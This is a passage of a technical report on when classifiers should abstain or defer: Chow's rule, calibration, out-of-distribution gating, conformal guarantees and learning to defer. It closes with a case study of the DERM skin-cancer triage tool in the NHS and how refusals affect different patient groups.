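Some developers would rather limit refusals to a fixed share of inputs, such as 10%. The best policy under that limit is to refuse the inputs with the lowest m. They then don't need to know c, but they still need to rank inputs by m.

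### Ten predictions at six thresholds

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier labels ten photographs, all in scope, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.52. It mislabels the photographs at 0.92, 0.66 and 0.52. In the table below, coverage is the share of the ten that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The last two columns use c = 0.2. "Actual cost" counts the errors that occurred, while "expected cost" treats each confidence as the true probability that the label is right.

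| Threshold | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Actual cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 3.0 | 1.98 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 2.4 | 1.48 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 1.6 | 1.34 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 1.8 | 1.28 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 2.2 | 1.37 |
| 0.94 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 1.4 | 1.49 |

Chow's threshold of 0.80 has the lowest expected loss. The six answers above it have error probabilities that add up to 0.48, and the four refusals contribute a loss of 0.8. On these ten photographs, a threshold of 0.94 would have produced a lower actual loss, because it happens to exclude the wrong answer at confidence 0.92. A developer who chose 0.94 for that reason would be fitting the threshold to one photograph. If the confidences are accurate, answers at 0.92 are wrong only 8% of the time, so refusing one adds a loss of 0.2 to avoid an expected loss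 of 0.08.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Risk can rise as the classifier answers less. Here it rises from 14.3% to 25% as coverage drops from 70% to 40%, because each refusal in that range removes a correct answer and leaves the error at 0.92 in place. The curve is also least certain at low coverage, because few answers remain. For example, three correct answers out of three only rule out an error rate above 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

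Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, which makes methods easy to compare. But a clinic whose classifier must give an answer for at least 90% of patients gains nothing from low risk at 30% coverage, so it should compare classifiers at the coverage it needs.

### Why the rule needs reliable probabilities

Chow's rule uses the true probability m, but a developer has only the classifier's confidence. Suppose that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time. If c is 0.2 and the developer uses confidence in place of m, the rule accepts these answers. Each then has an expected cost of 0.25, while refusing would cost 0.2.

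A classifier is calibrated if, among answers with a confidence of t, a share t is correct. Developers can often repair poor calibration with labelled test examples. If answers with a confidence of 0.93 are right 80% of the time, developers who want answers to be at least 80% likely to be right can set the threshold at 0.93.

Calibration is necessary for using the rule this way, but it doesn't make a score useful. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, it would refuse every input, because its score doesn't separate the clear photographs from the doubtful ones.

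The rule handles ambiguity well, but even perfect probabilities for cats and dogs do not help with an aeroplane. The close-up of brown fur has an m of 0.5, so answering has an expected loss of 0.5 and the classifier should refuse. Any answer for the aeroplane has a loss of 1, but the classifier still answers because its confidence of 0.953 is well above the threshold of 0.8. Adding the aeroplane to the ten photographs raises the selective risk at the 0.94 threshold from 0% to 25%.

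A confidence threshold can even refuse familiar inputs before unfamiliar ones. An earlier version of a Google Research paper, *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2023), proves this for classifiers that meet a class missing from their training data. The following invented photographs show how. The classifier has no label for wolves, so it divides the probabilities for cat and dog by their sum.

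| Photograph | True chance of cat | True chance of dog | True chance of wolf | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 (dog) |

If the only aim is to keep wolves out, the gate should refuse photograph B before A. A confidence threshold refuses A first because B has higher confidence. The most likely known label has the same true probability, 0.45, in both photographs, and B's confidence is higher only because B is more likely to show a wolf.

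### How many accepted inputs are out of scope

To see how much a gate helps, let q be the share of all inputs that are out of scope. Let a be the share of in-scope inputs that the gate accepts, and b the share of out-of-scope inputs that it accepts. Out of all inputs, a share qb is out of scope and accepted, and a share (1 − q)a is in scope and accepted. The out-of-scope share of accepted inputs is therefore

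qb / (qb + (1 − q)a)

Take a = 0.95 and b = 0.60, which is slightly better than the image gates that Li and colleagues tested.

| Out-of-scope share of all inputs (q) | Out-of-scope share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 38.7% |

The same gate can thus be adequate in one deployment and poor in another. The odds that an accepted input is out of scope equal the odds before the gate multiplied by b/a, which is 0.63 here. At q = 10%, the odds before the gate are 1 to 9. To bring the out-of-scope share of accepted inputs down to 1%, a gate with the same a could accept only 8.6% of out-of-scope inputs at q = 10%, and only 2.2% at q = 30%.

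A written rule that runs before the classifier scores an input can remove many out-of-scope inputs. Suppose a wildlife classifier at the edge of a maize field has no label for sheep or a few other animals, and 100 of every 1,000 pictures show one of them. A shepherd brings a flock past the camera at the same hour every morning, so the farmer adds a rule that refuses all pictures from that hour. This removes two thirds of the out-of-scope pictures. The rule refuses no in-scope pictures if no other animals pass during that hour, but if a tenth of the in-scope pictures also come from then, the farmer loses those.

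| Gate | In-scope pictures answered, of 900 | Out-of-scope pictures answered, of 100 | Out-of-scope share of answers | In-scope coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| Score only | 855 | 60 | 6.6% | 95% |
| Rule, then score; no in-scope pictures lost to the rule | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 95% |
| Rule, then score; a tenth lost to the rule | about 770 | 20 | 2.5% | 85.5% |

In the last row, the rule prevents 40 wrong answers but refuses about 85 in-scope pictures. Under Chow's costs, if we ignore the classifier's errors on in-scope pictures, each prevented wrong answer lowers the total by 1 − c and each refused in-scope picture raises it by c. The rule is therefore worthwhile when c is below about 0.32. To match the rule, a stricter score threshold would have to cut b from 60% to 20% and keep in-scope coverage at 85.5% or higher.

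These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The score accepts 60% of the out-of-scope pictures that remain after the rule, just as it did before. This may be false, because a rule can remove the inputs that the score would have caught anyway. In the worst case, all 40 pictures that the score refuses come from the shepherd's hour. The score then accepts every remaining out-of-scope picture, and their share of answers is 3.8% instead of 2.3%. In the best case, the score refuses all the pictures that the rule missed, and the share is zero.
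- The rule and the score refuse in-scope pictures independently. If they don't, in-scope coverage in the last row could be anywhere from 85% to 90%.
- The values of a and b come from pictures like those the camera will take. A value of b from a benchmark of textures and plants says little about sheep.
- The share q stays the same. The farmer can estimate it by checking a random sample of stored pictures, but if 20 of 200 are out of scope, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. It will also change if a neighbour buys goats.
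- Every answer to an out-of-scope input is wrong. This holds when no label fits, but not always when the input only breaks a condition of use.

### Combining doubt about the label with doubt about the input

The sheep example applies one gate after another. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) derived the best way to combine both kinds of doubt in a single decision in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They write P_in for the training distribution and P_out for the distribution of inputs from outside it. Because they count every answer to an outside input as a mistake, their outside inputs are closer to what this report calls out-of-scope inputs than to familiar animals in unfamiliar light.

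The rule is to refuse an input x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max P_in(y|x)) + c_out × P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

The first term multiplies the chance that the most likely label is wrong, given that the input comes from inside, by the weight on such errors. In the second term, the density ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) compares how common inputs like x are outside and inside, so a ratio of 10 means they are ten times as common outside. The weight c_out is the penalty for answering an outside input, and c_in, on the right, is the penalty for refusing an inside one. If P_in(x) is zero, meaning that inputs like x never occur inside, the rule is always to refuse.

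The proof compares two losses, much as Chow's does. Refusing inputs like x gives a loss of c_in × P_in(x). Answering them gives a loss of (1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(x) × (1 − max P_in(y|x)) for errors on inside inputs, plus c_out × P_out(x) for outside ones. Dividing both losses by P_in(x) gives the rule. When c_out is zero, the second term of the answering loss disappears and the rule becomes Chow's. When c_in + c_out equals 1, the first term disappears and the rule only detects outside inputs.

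The weights are easier to interpret in Chow's terms. Suppose any wrong answer costs 1, any refusal costs c, and a share q of inputs comes from outside. With m for the highest label probability and r for the density ratio, the rule becomes: refuse when

(1 − m) + (1 − c) × q/(1 − q) × r > c

This is Chow's rule, except that the probability of a correct answer also accounts for the chance that the input came from outside. The table applies the rule to invented inputs, with c set to 0.2. Each sum is the left-hand side of the rule, so the classifier refuses an input when its sum exceeds 0.2.

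| Input | m | r | Sum at q = 10% | Sum at q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.953 | 0.1 | 0.06: answer | 0.08: answer |
| Close-up of brown fur | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51: refuse | 0.53: refuse |
| Aeroplane | 0.953 | 50 | 4.49: refuse | 17.2: refuse |
| Slightly odd, slightly doubtful cat | 0.88 | 1 | 0.21: refuse | 0.46: refuse |
| Wolf that looks much like a dog | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.09: answer | 0.22: refuse |

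The odd cat shows why combining the terms can be worthwhile. At q = 10%, its label doubt of 0.12 and its density term of 0.09 are each too small to justify a refusal, but their sum is large enough. The wolf shows that the right decision about a picture depends on how common outside inputs are at the camera's location. If they are rare, a picture like this is probably a dog and the classifier should answer, but if they are common, it should refuse.

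The main difficulty is that nobody knows the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to estimate it. If developers have only familiar examples, they can insert an existing detection score in place of the ratio. If they also have unlabelled inputs from daily use, they can do better:

1. Train a network to tell training inputs from the unlabelled ones. Its output gives the ratio of P_mix to P_in, where P_mix is the distribution of the unlabelled mixture.
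2. Average this ratio over inputs that are certainly from inside. Outside inputs contribute nothing to the mixture there, so the average estimates the inside share of the mixture, say 0.9.
3. Subtract 0.9 from the ratio for a new input and divide by the outside share, 0.1. If the network's ratio is 1.9, the density ratio is (1.9 − 0.9)/0.1 = 10.

The researchers tested the combined rule on image collections in which half of the test pictures came from outside the familiar classes. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve whose risk includes answers to outside pictures, so lower values are better. In one experiment, the network had 100 familiar classes, and 10% of the unlabelled pictures were the same kind of outside picture used in the test. Across six outside collections, the area was 0.31 to 0.39 for plain confidence and 0.20 to 0.23 for the combined rule.

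Most of that improvement seems to come from the unlabelled pictures rather than from the formula. An existing method that also trained on them reached 0.22 to 0.24, and the combined rule beat it on all six collections, but only by about 0.02. The advantage also depends on which unlabelled pictures are used. When they came from a general collection and the test used photographs of house numbers, the area was 0.289, only slightly better than the 0.307 for plain confidence.

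When no outside pictures are available, the combined rule's performance depends on the detection score. On ImageNet, the rule beat plain confidence on five of eight outside collections with one score, but did worse on all eight with another. SIRC, an older method that multiplies confidence by the detection score, stayed within about 0.01 of plain confidence on every collection, even with the poor score. The combined rule is optimal when its inputs are correct, but a less principled formula can be safer when they are not. A developer without examples of likely outside pictures has no good way to tell which case applies.

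### What threshold guarantees promise

Some methods guarantee a limit on the error rate. In the simplest one, developers fix a threshold in advance, check a sample of accepted answers, and apply the 3/n bound used earlier for testing labels. If they find no mistakes in 300 answers, the limit is about 1%. If they instead try 20 thresholds on the same sample and choose one because it shows no errors, that result is more likely to be luck. Dividing the allowed 5% failure chance among the 20 thresholds corrects for this, but raises the limit for the same 300 correct answers to about 2%.

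Conformal prediction keeps a set of possible labels for each input. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, these sets contain the correct label at least 95% of the time. A two-label system answers only when exactly one label remains. The guarantee applies to all the sets, including those that lead to refusals, so fewer than 95% of the answers may be correct.

Suppose the system processes 1,000 inputs and makes exactly 50 errors in this sense. An empty set is always an error because it omits the correct label, and a set with both labels is never an error. If 10 sets are empty, 690 have one label and 300 have both, the other 40 errors are all among the 690 answers, and the selective risk is 5.8%. With no empty sets and only 500 answers, the selective risk would be 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this error rate. They also point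 out that the exact guarantee applies when the system receives the correct label after each prediction and updates itself. A system with a fixed set of calibration examples has a weaker guarantee that holds only with high probability over the choice of those examples.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) gives a guarantee specifically for accepted inputs. The method first sets a confidence threshold so that the system accepts at least a chosen share of inputs. It then builds a set of labels for each accepted input, using only calibration examples that also passed the threshold, so that the average loss among accepted inputs stays below a chosen limit. Choosing the threshold from the calibration examples alone would treat the new input differently from the others and break the proof, so the exact version recomputes the threshold with each new input included. A faster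 version skips this step and has a guarantee that holds with high probability. Both versions can return several labels for an accepted input, and a set with both "cat" and "dog" counts as correct for any cat or dog. A product that needs one label would have to refuse these inputs too, and the guarantee doesn't cover those further refusals.

The conformal guarantees hold if the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Roughly, the new input has to come from the same source as the calibration examples. The guarantees don't depend on the shape of the data distribution or the quality of the classifier, but a poor classifier produces more refusals or larger sets.

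The assumption fails for an aeroplane if the calibration set contains only cats and dogs. Suppose a developer has a valid guarantee that at most 4% of accepted in-scope inputs get a wrong label. With the gate from the earlier calculation, up to 10.3% of all accepted inputs get a wrong label if 10% of inputs are out of scope, and up to 24.5% if 30% are. The guarantee still holds for in-scope inputs, but users see the higher rate. The developer could include out-of-scope examples in the calibration set and count any answer to them as wrong. The guarantee would then cover out-of-scope inputs too, but only while their kinds and their share stay the same.

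The guarantees also apply only to the average error rate across accepted inputs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 accepted pictures show dogs, with an error rate of 3%, and 100 show cats, with an error rate of 23%. The overall rate is 5%, which satisfies a 5% limit, but someone who wants to find cats would miss 23 of the 100 accepted cat pictures.

### The gap between real and ideal selective classifiers

Even when every input is in scope, real classifiers do worse than an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference the selective classification gap. Let A be the classifier's accuracy when it answers everything, and v its coverage. With a perfect ranking, its accuracy on the inputs it answers would be 1 if v is at most A, and A/v if v is larger.

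The ten photographs have A = 0.7, so a perfect ranking would put the seven correct answers first.

| Coverage | Accuracy with perfect ranking | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 40% | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 60% | 100% | 83.3% | 16.7 points |
| 70% | 100% | 85.7% | 14.3 points |
| 80% | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources and argue that it can be no larger than their sum.

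| Source | What it measures | What may reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs | Repeated labelling, which removes annotators' mistakes but not real ambiguity |
| Approximation error | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost because the score accepted the wrong inputs | A score that orders inputs differently, such as one from an ensemble |
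| Statistical noise | Uncertainty from a limited test set, which halves when the set is four times as large | More test data |
| Other slack | Imperfect training and changes between training and deployment | Adapting the model to the place of use |

The sum of the five numbers is an upper limit on the gap, so it can exceed the gap. One change can also affect several of the numbers. The formula for approximation error also seems to have a flaw. Suppose every input has a 40% chance of belonging to class 1, and a classifier labels all of them 1. At 40% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 40%, a gap of 60 points. Bayes noise accounts for 40 points and the ranking error is zero. The published formula gives an approximation error of zero, although the classifier always picks the less likely label. Defining approximation error as the accuracy lost relative to the best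 possible classifier accounts for the missing 20 points. The list is still a useful guide to possible causes, but not an exact account.

The experiments support the general picture. On image collections, gaps were smaller for larger networks and wider for pictures on which annotators disagreed. The researchers also tested Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap over all coverage levels was 0.107 for the smaller model and 0.082 for one three times its size. The smaller model's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The researchers chose these quarters by how well people and language models agreed on the answers, so some of the "noisy" questions may simply be hard.

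A calibration correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the same inputs above the threshold at any given coverage. It therefore can't change the risk-coverage curve, but it can help a developer find the right point on the curve for a given c.

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all raw scores by a constant T before softmax. This never changes how inputs rank by confidence when there are two labels, but it occasionally does when there are three. For example, an input with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 has a confidence of 0.576, and one with scores of 0, −0.1 and −3 has 0.512. At T = 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. Such reversals had little effect in the experiments, where temperature scaling improved calibration and left the gap almost unchanged.

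Averaging an ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Ensembles can be good at ranking answers to familiar inputs, although they are weak at detecting unfamiliar ones. Developers can check whether a better ranking is possible by training a second, small network to predict the classifier's errors. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is ranking some inputs badly. In the tests with 100 image classes, this second network predicted errors much better than ordinary confidence scores did, but hardly better than the ensemble's scores did.

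The gap widened when the test pictures were blurred or noisy, and when tissue images came from a hospital that had not supplied training data. A threshold that gave an acceptable risk before deployment can therefore fail on in-scope inputs too. Rabanser and Papernot leave the rejection of out-of-distribution inputs to future work, and their analysis treats all errors as equally serious. A skin cancer service would need a version that gives much more weight to a missed melanoma than to an unnecessary referral.

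## What happens to the cases a classifier hands over

When a classifier returns no label for a photograph of a mole, the patient still needs to know whether the mole is cancer. Whether the refusal helps depends on what the service does next:

- **Refusing and stopping.** The software returns no label, and nobody has the job of finding one. An ecologist loses little if this happens to a few wildlife pictures, but a patient could lose months.
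- **Asking for a better input.** This works if the fault lies in the picture, as it often did in the US trial of IDx-DR, where retakes and eye drops rescued most of the failed photographs.
- **Deferring.** The case goes to a named person or system. This helps only if the recipient has the information, skill and time to decide. The operator in the Tempe crash got her alert too late to decide anything.

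Retaking a photograph of a mole under a toenail doesn't help if the classifier isn't meant for nails. A dermatologist can do little with a blurred picture that a nurse could have retaken in a minute.

### Comparing the model's errors with the expert's

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, but deferring to a doctor is a worse choice when the doctor is likely to be wrong. Learning to defer takes this into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) add up the losses of the whole system, counting the loss from the model's answer when the model decides a case, and the loss from the expert's answer plus any cost of the expert's time when the expert decides.

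For a given input, let m be the probability that the model's best label is right, e the probability that the expert is right, and k the cost of consulting the expert, measured in errors. If all errors are equally bad, the system should defer when

(1 − e) + k < 1 − m

Take two invented skin lesions, with k set to 0.05.

| Lesion | Model is right (m) | Dermatologist is right (e) | Expected loss, model | Expected loss, dermatologist | Who should decide |
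|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Model |
| B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Dermatologist |

A gate that defers whenever the model's confidence is below 0.8 would do the opposite. It would send lesion A to a dermatologist, who is more likely than the model to get it wrong, and leave lesion B to the model even though a dermatologist is more likely to get it right. The expected number of errors on the two lesions would be 0.50 instead of 0.33.

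To estimate e, developers need past cases that record both the correct label and the expert's answer. They could train the classifier first, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then learns nothing from the expert's strengths. In their hypothetical example, a classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, and there are two groups of patients. No line can separate the classes in the larger group, but the expert classifies that group perfectly. A line would work well for the smaller group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and ends up fitting neither, but one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and be fitted mainly to the smaller one.

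Their method adds one output, "defer", to the network's labels. For each training example, the loss is

−log(probability of the correct label) − log(probability of "defer"), with the second term counted only if the expert was right

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for the best label approaches m/(1 + e) and the output for "defer" approaches e/(1 + e). For lesion B, these outputs are 0.46 and 0.49, so the network defers. This version ignores k, but developers can add it to the loss.

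Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, but the X-ray experts were simulated. Real experts differ, and each may do worse at the end of a long day. More recent work, such as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), covers how to choose among several experts. The estimates of m and e come from past cases and can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar kind of lesion, so a service that learns when to defer still needs written rules for inputs outside its scope.

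### DERM's labels and severity rule

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the British company Skin Analytics, relies on fixed rules and, as its published studies describe it, does not compare its accuracy with a doctor's case by case. It is used in the English National Health Service (NHS) urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, which aims to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. A family doctor refers the patient, and trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that touches the skin.

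NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, conditionally recommended DERM in May 2025. Its guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE updated parts of the guidance in March 2026 but did not change the recommendations.

| DERM's label | What happens next |
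|---|---|
| Melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma (the three main skin cancers) | An NHS dermatologist reviews the case |
| Intraepidermal carcinoma or actinic keratosis (early changes that can become cancer) | An NHS dermatologist reviews the case |
| Atypical naevus (an irregular mole) | A dermatologist reviews the case at the two hospitals with published results |
| Benign | The patient leaves the urgent pathway, with advice on when to seek help again |

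DERM's "benign" label combines six kinds of harmless lesion that lead to the same action. It is also the only label that can end a patient's urgent assessment without a doctor reviewing the case, so DERM's most dangerous mistake would be to label a cancer benign.

A severity rule makes that mistake less likely. As Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, explain, DERM gives each lesion type a score, and the scores add up to 1. Each type has its own threshold, and DERM returns the most serious type whose score exceeds its threshold. Suppose a lesion scores 0.85 for benign, 0.08 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.07 for melanoma, and the threshold for melanoma is 0.05. DERM returns "melanoma", although it gives that diagnosis the lowest score of the three. (These numbers are invented.)

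*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports results from hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. The newer of two DERM versions labelled 540 Birmingham lesions "melanoma", and 58 of them were melanomas, so the label means something closer to "melanoma not ruled out".

This caution also helps with cancers that have no label of their own. The lesions DERM assessed at the two hospitals included 19 rare skin cancers, and it labelled 16 of them melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. All 16 labels were wrong, but they sent the patients to a dermatologist. It labelled the other three benign. One was a lymphoma, and two were melanomas beneath the skin's surface that a review panel later judged unsuitable for the service.

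### The lesions DERM does not assess

The written rules that staff apply before giving DERM a picture should have excluded those two melanomas. The rules exclude patients under 18, lesions too large for the 15-millimetre lens, open ulcers, earlier biopsy sites, and lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. They also exclude lesions under nails, on the genitals, on mucosal surfaces such as the inside of the mouth, and on the palms and soles (acral skin).

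NICE found that studies excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of such characteristics, and the share was about 25% in the company's NHS data. At Birmingham and West Suffolk, 3,575 of 14,500 cases (24.7%) did not receive a DERM assessment. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) list the reasons in *Response*.

| Reason | Cases | Could a better picture help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too large for the lens | 786 | Only with a larger lens and new tests |
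| Open or ulcerated | 693 | No |
| Hair, tattoos or scars | 588 | Rarely |
| Network or image quality problems | 498 | Often |
| Nails, mucosal or acral skin | 435 | No |
| Several exclusions | 403 | Rarely |
| No dermoscopic picture possible | 153 | Sometimes |
| Earlier biopsy or genital location | 19 | No |

The middle rows show why the service needs more than a "try again" message. Even if staff fixed every network, quality and capture problem, they would recover only 651 of the 3,575 cases, or 18%. The rest need a person, a different lens or a classifier tested on those lesions.

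Staff must also use an approved phone and lens. When Marsden, Morgan and colleagues photographed the same lesions with an iPhone 6S and a Samsung Galaxy S10, DERM gave both pictures the same label only 60.3% of the time. A later audit at the two hospitals found that, despite this rule, staff had used an unapproved lens for a small number of pictures.

### Accuracy in four sets of results

For DERM, only the three cancer labels count as a positive result in this table.

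| Evidence | DERM: sensitivity, specificity | Doctors: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Company's NHS data, 2020 to 2023 | 97%, not stated | Not measured |
| Thomas and colleagues, older version | 96.0% to 99.3%, 33.1% to 45.0% | Not measured |
| Thomas and colleagues, newer version | 98.9% to 100%, 60.6% to 64.8% | Not measured |
| Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024 | 94.0%, 73.3% | From photographs: 97.0%, 71.9% |
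| Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023 | 96.0%, 45.0% | Face to face: 93.8%, 77.4% |

The fourth row comes from *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024), which compared DERM with teledermatology, where dermatologists assess photographs remotely. The figures are for the thresholds hospitals used in practice. NICE also gives a specificity of 42%, which the company took from real-world data and used in its cost model.

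NICE gives the specificity for cancer at Birmingham and West Suffolk as 70.1% to 73.4%. In Thomas and colleagues' results, however, those figures are the share of benign lesions that DERM labelled benign, and they exclude pre-cancers and atypical naevi, which are harder to tell from cancer. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in *Real-world post-deployment performance*, calculate that the newer version of DERM labelled only 78 of 193 atypical naevi at Birmingham as something other than cancer.

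The comparisons with doctors are also less certain than the precise figures make them look. In the 2023 study, one dermatologist's diagnosis counted as the truth for lesions without a biopsy, which probably makes the face-to-face results look better than they were. In the 2024 study, nobody followed up 35 lesions that DERM called malignant and the teledermatologists discharged, so any cancers among them would be counted as correct discharges. Skin Analytics employees co-wrote all three studies.

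### Following 1,000 lesions

Suppose family doctors refer 1,000 lesions and staff exclude 250 of them. NICE reports that about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. If that rate applies equally to excluded and assessed lesions, the 750 that DERM assesses include 45 cancers and 705 other lesions. The table uses a sensitivity of 97%.

| Outcome | Specificity 42% | Specificity 73.3% |
|---|---|---|
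| Excluded and sent to a dermatologist | 250 | 250 |
| Non-cancerous lesions discharged | 296 | 517 |
| Cancers missed | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Lesions a dermatologist still has to review | about 703 | about 482 |

The figure of 517 is an upper limit, because Marsden, Kemos and colleagues counted a pre-cancer or atypical-naevus label as correct for any non-cancerous lesion, and those labels do not lead to discharge. Thomas and colleagues' counts allow a more direct estimate. The newer version labelled 1,430 of 2,405 non-cancerous lesions (59%) benign at Birmingham and 302 of 574 (53%) in West Suffolk. At those rates, it would discharge between 371 and 419 of the 705. Not all of these would be harmless, since 97 of the 1,430 Birmingham lesions were pre-cancers or atypical naevi.

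The number of missed cancers depends on prevalence. Anderson and colleagues calculate that 12.6% of patients at the two hospitals had skin cancer, counting basal cell carcinomas. At that rate, DERM would miss about three cancers in every 1,000 referrals.

The assumption of equal prevalence is probably wrong too. In the 2024 trial, the researchers left 78 lesions out of the main analysis, and 7 of these (9%) were melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas, compared with 21 (2.7%) of the 789 they analysed. The numbers are small, but large or scarred lesions may well be more dangerous than average. If excluded lesions were three times as likely to be cancer and the overall rate stayed at 6%, each group would contain 30 of the 60 cancers. DERM would then miss about one cancer, and detecting the 30 in the excluded quarter would depend on how quickly and accurately a dermatologist assessed those lesions.

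### Who bears the refusals

An older eye-screening project shows why it matters where cases go after a classifier refuses them. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google described a retinopathy classifier used in 11 clinics in Thailand. The classifier rejected about a fifth of the photographs, many of them taken in poorly lit rooms. The clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease, so poor lighting meant an extra journey for some patients.

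The US trial of IDx-DR did not examine how many such patients reach a specialist. At Birmingham and West Suffolk, a hospital dermatologist reviewed the excluded cases remotely, using photographs and notes that staff had already collected. Excluded patients therefore didn't need to make another trip at that stage, but they still had to wait for a doctor.

That wait affects some groups more than others. NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have acral lesions, which carry a higher risk of cancer and which DERM cannot assess. These patients usually go straight to a dermatologist. This may be safer than a DERM assessment, but they do not benefit from the faster route.

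NICE also requires a healthcare professional to review DERM's result for anyone with black or brown skin, because there is so little evidence for these groups. Less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. Thomas and colleagues had confirmed outcomes for 94 lesions in people with the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which classify skin by how it reacts to the sun. Only one lesion was a cancer and two were pre-cancers. DERM referred all three, but three cases are too few to rule out a high miss rate.

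The same data suggest that false alarms may be more common on dark skin. DERM labelled 39 of the 88 benign lesions in this group (44%) as benign. At the rates its two versions achieved for all Birmingham patients, it would have labelled about 58 of them benign. Staff did not always record skin type, so the group may not be typical. NICE says that more recent company data showed no missed cancers on dark skin, but that finding does not address false alarms. The March 2026 revision of NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists accuracy in these skin types as essential evidence. It also moved the comparison with teledermatology from essential to supporting evidence.

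### How refusing can widen the gap between groups

Having a classifier refuse whenever it is unsure, whatever the patient's skin colour, may not spare a hospital from needing a special rule. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) shows why such refusals can magnify disparities between groups.

| Group | Correct with no refusals | Answered after refusals | Correct among those answered |
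|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 900 patients | 810 (90%) | 615 | 600 (98%) |
| Minority, 100 patients | 60 (60%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Everyone | 870 (87%) | 655 | 620 (95%) |

Refusals raise overall accuracy from 87% to 95%, but the classifier refuses 60% of minority-group cases, compared with 32% for the majority, and its remaining answers for the minority are less accurate than before. Accuracy drops in the minority group when the classifier makes many of its errors there with high confidence, so that refusals remove mostly correct answers.

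Jones and colleagues found confident errors of this kind on five image and text datasets. One contained chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube, who most need a diagnosis.

The effect on the worst-off group's accuracy varied across the five collections. On photographs of faces classified by hair colour, it fell steadily as the classifier refused more cases. On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier refused half of all cases, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. On the other three collections, including the X-rays, it rose at some levels of refusal and fell at others. The researchers chose collections in which networks were known to learn misleading shortcuts, so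 the problem may be milder elsewhere.

Their remedy is to make accuracy similar across groups before the network refuses any cases. Networks trained this way became more accurate for every group when they refused more cases, but the training requires a record of each example's group. Many hospitals lack this record, and Thomas and colleagues had no recorded skin type for 3,808 of their 8,571 lesions.

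None of this shows that DERM has such a gap, but it does explain the advantage of basing review on skin colour rather than on the classifier's confidence. A skin colour rule sends doctors the confident errors that a confidence rule would let through.

### The case for and against a second read

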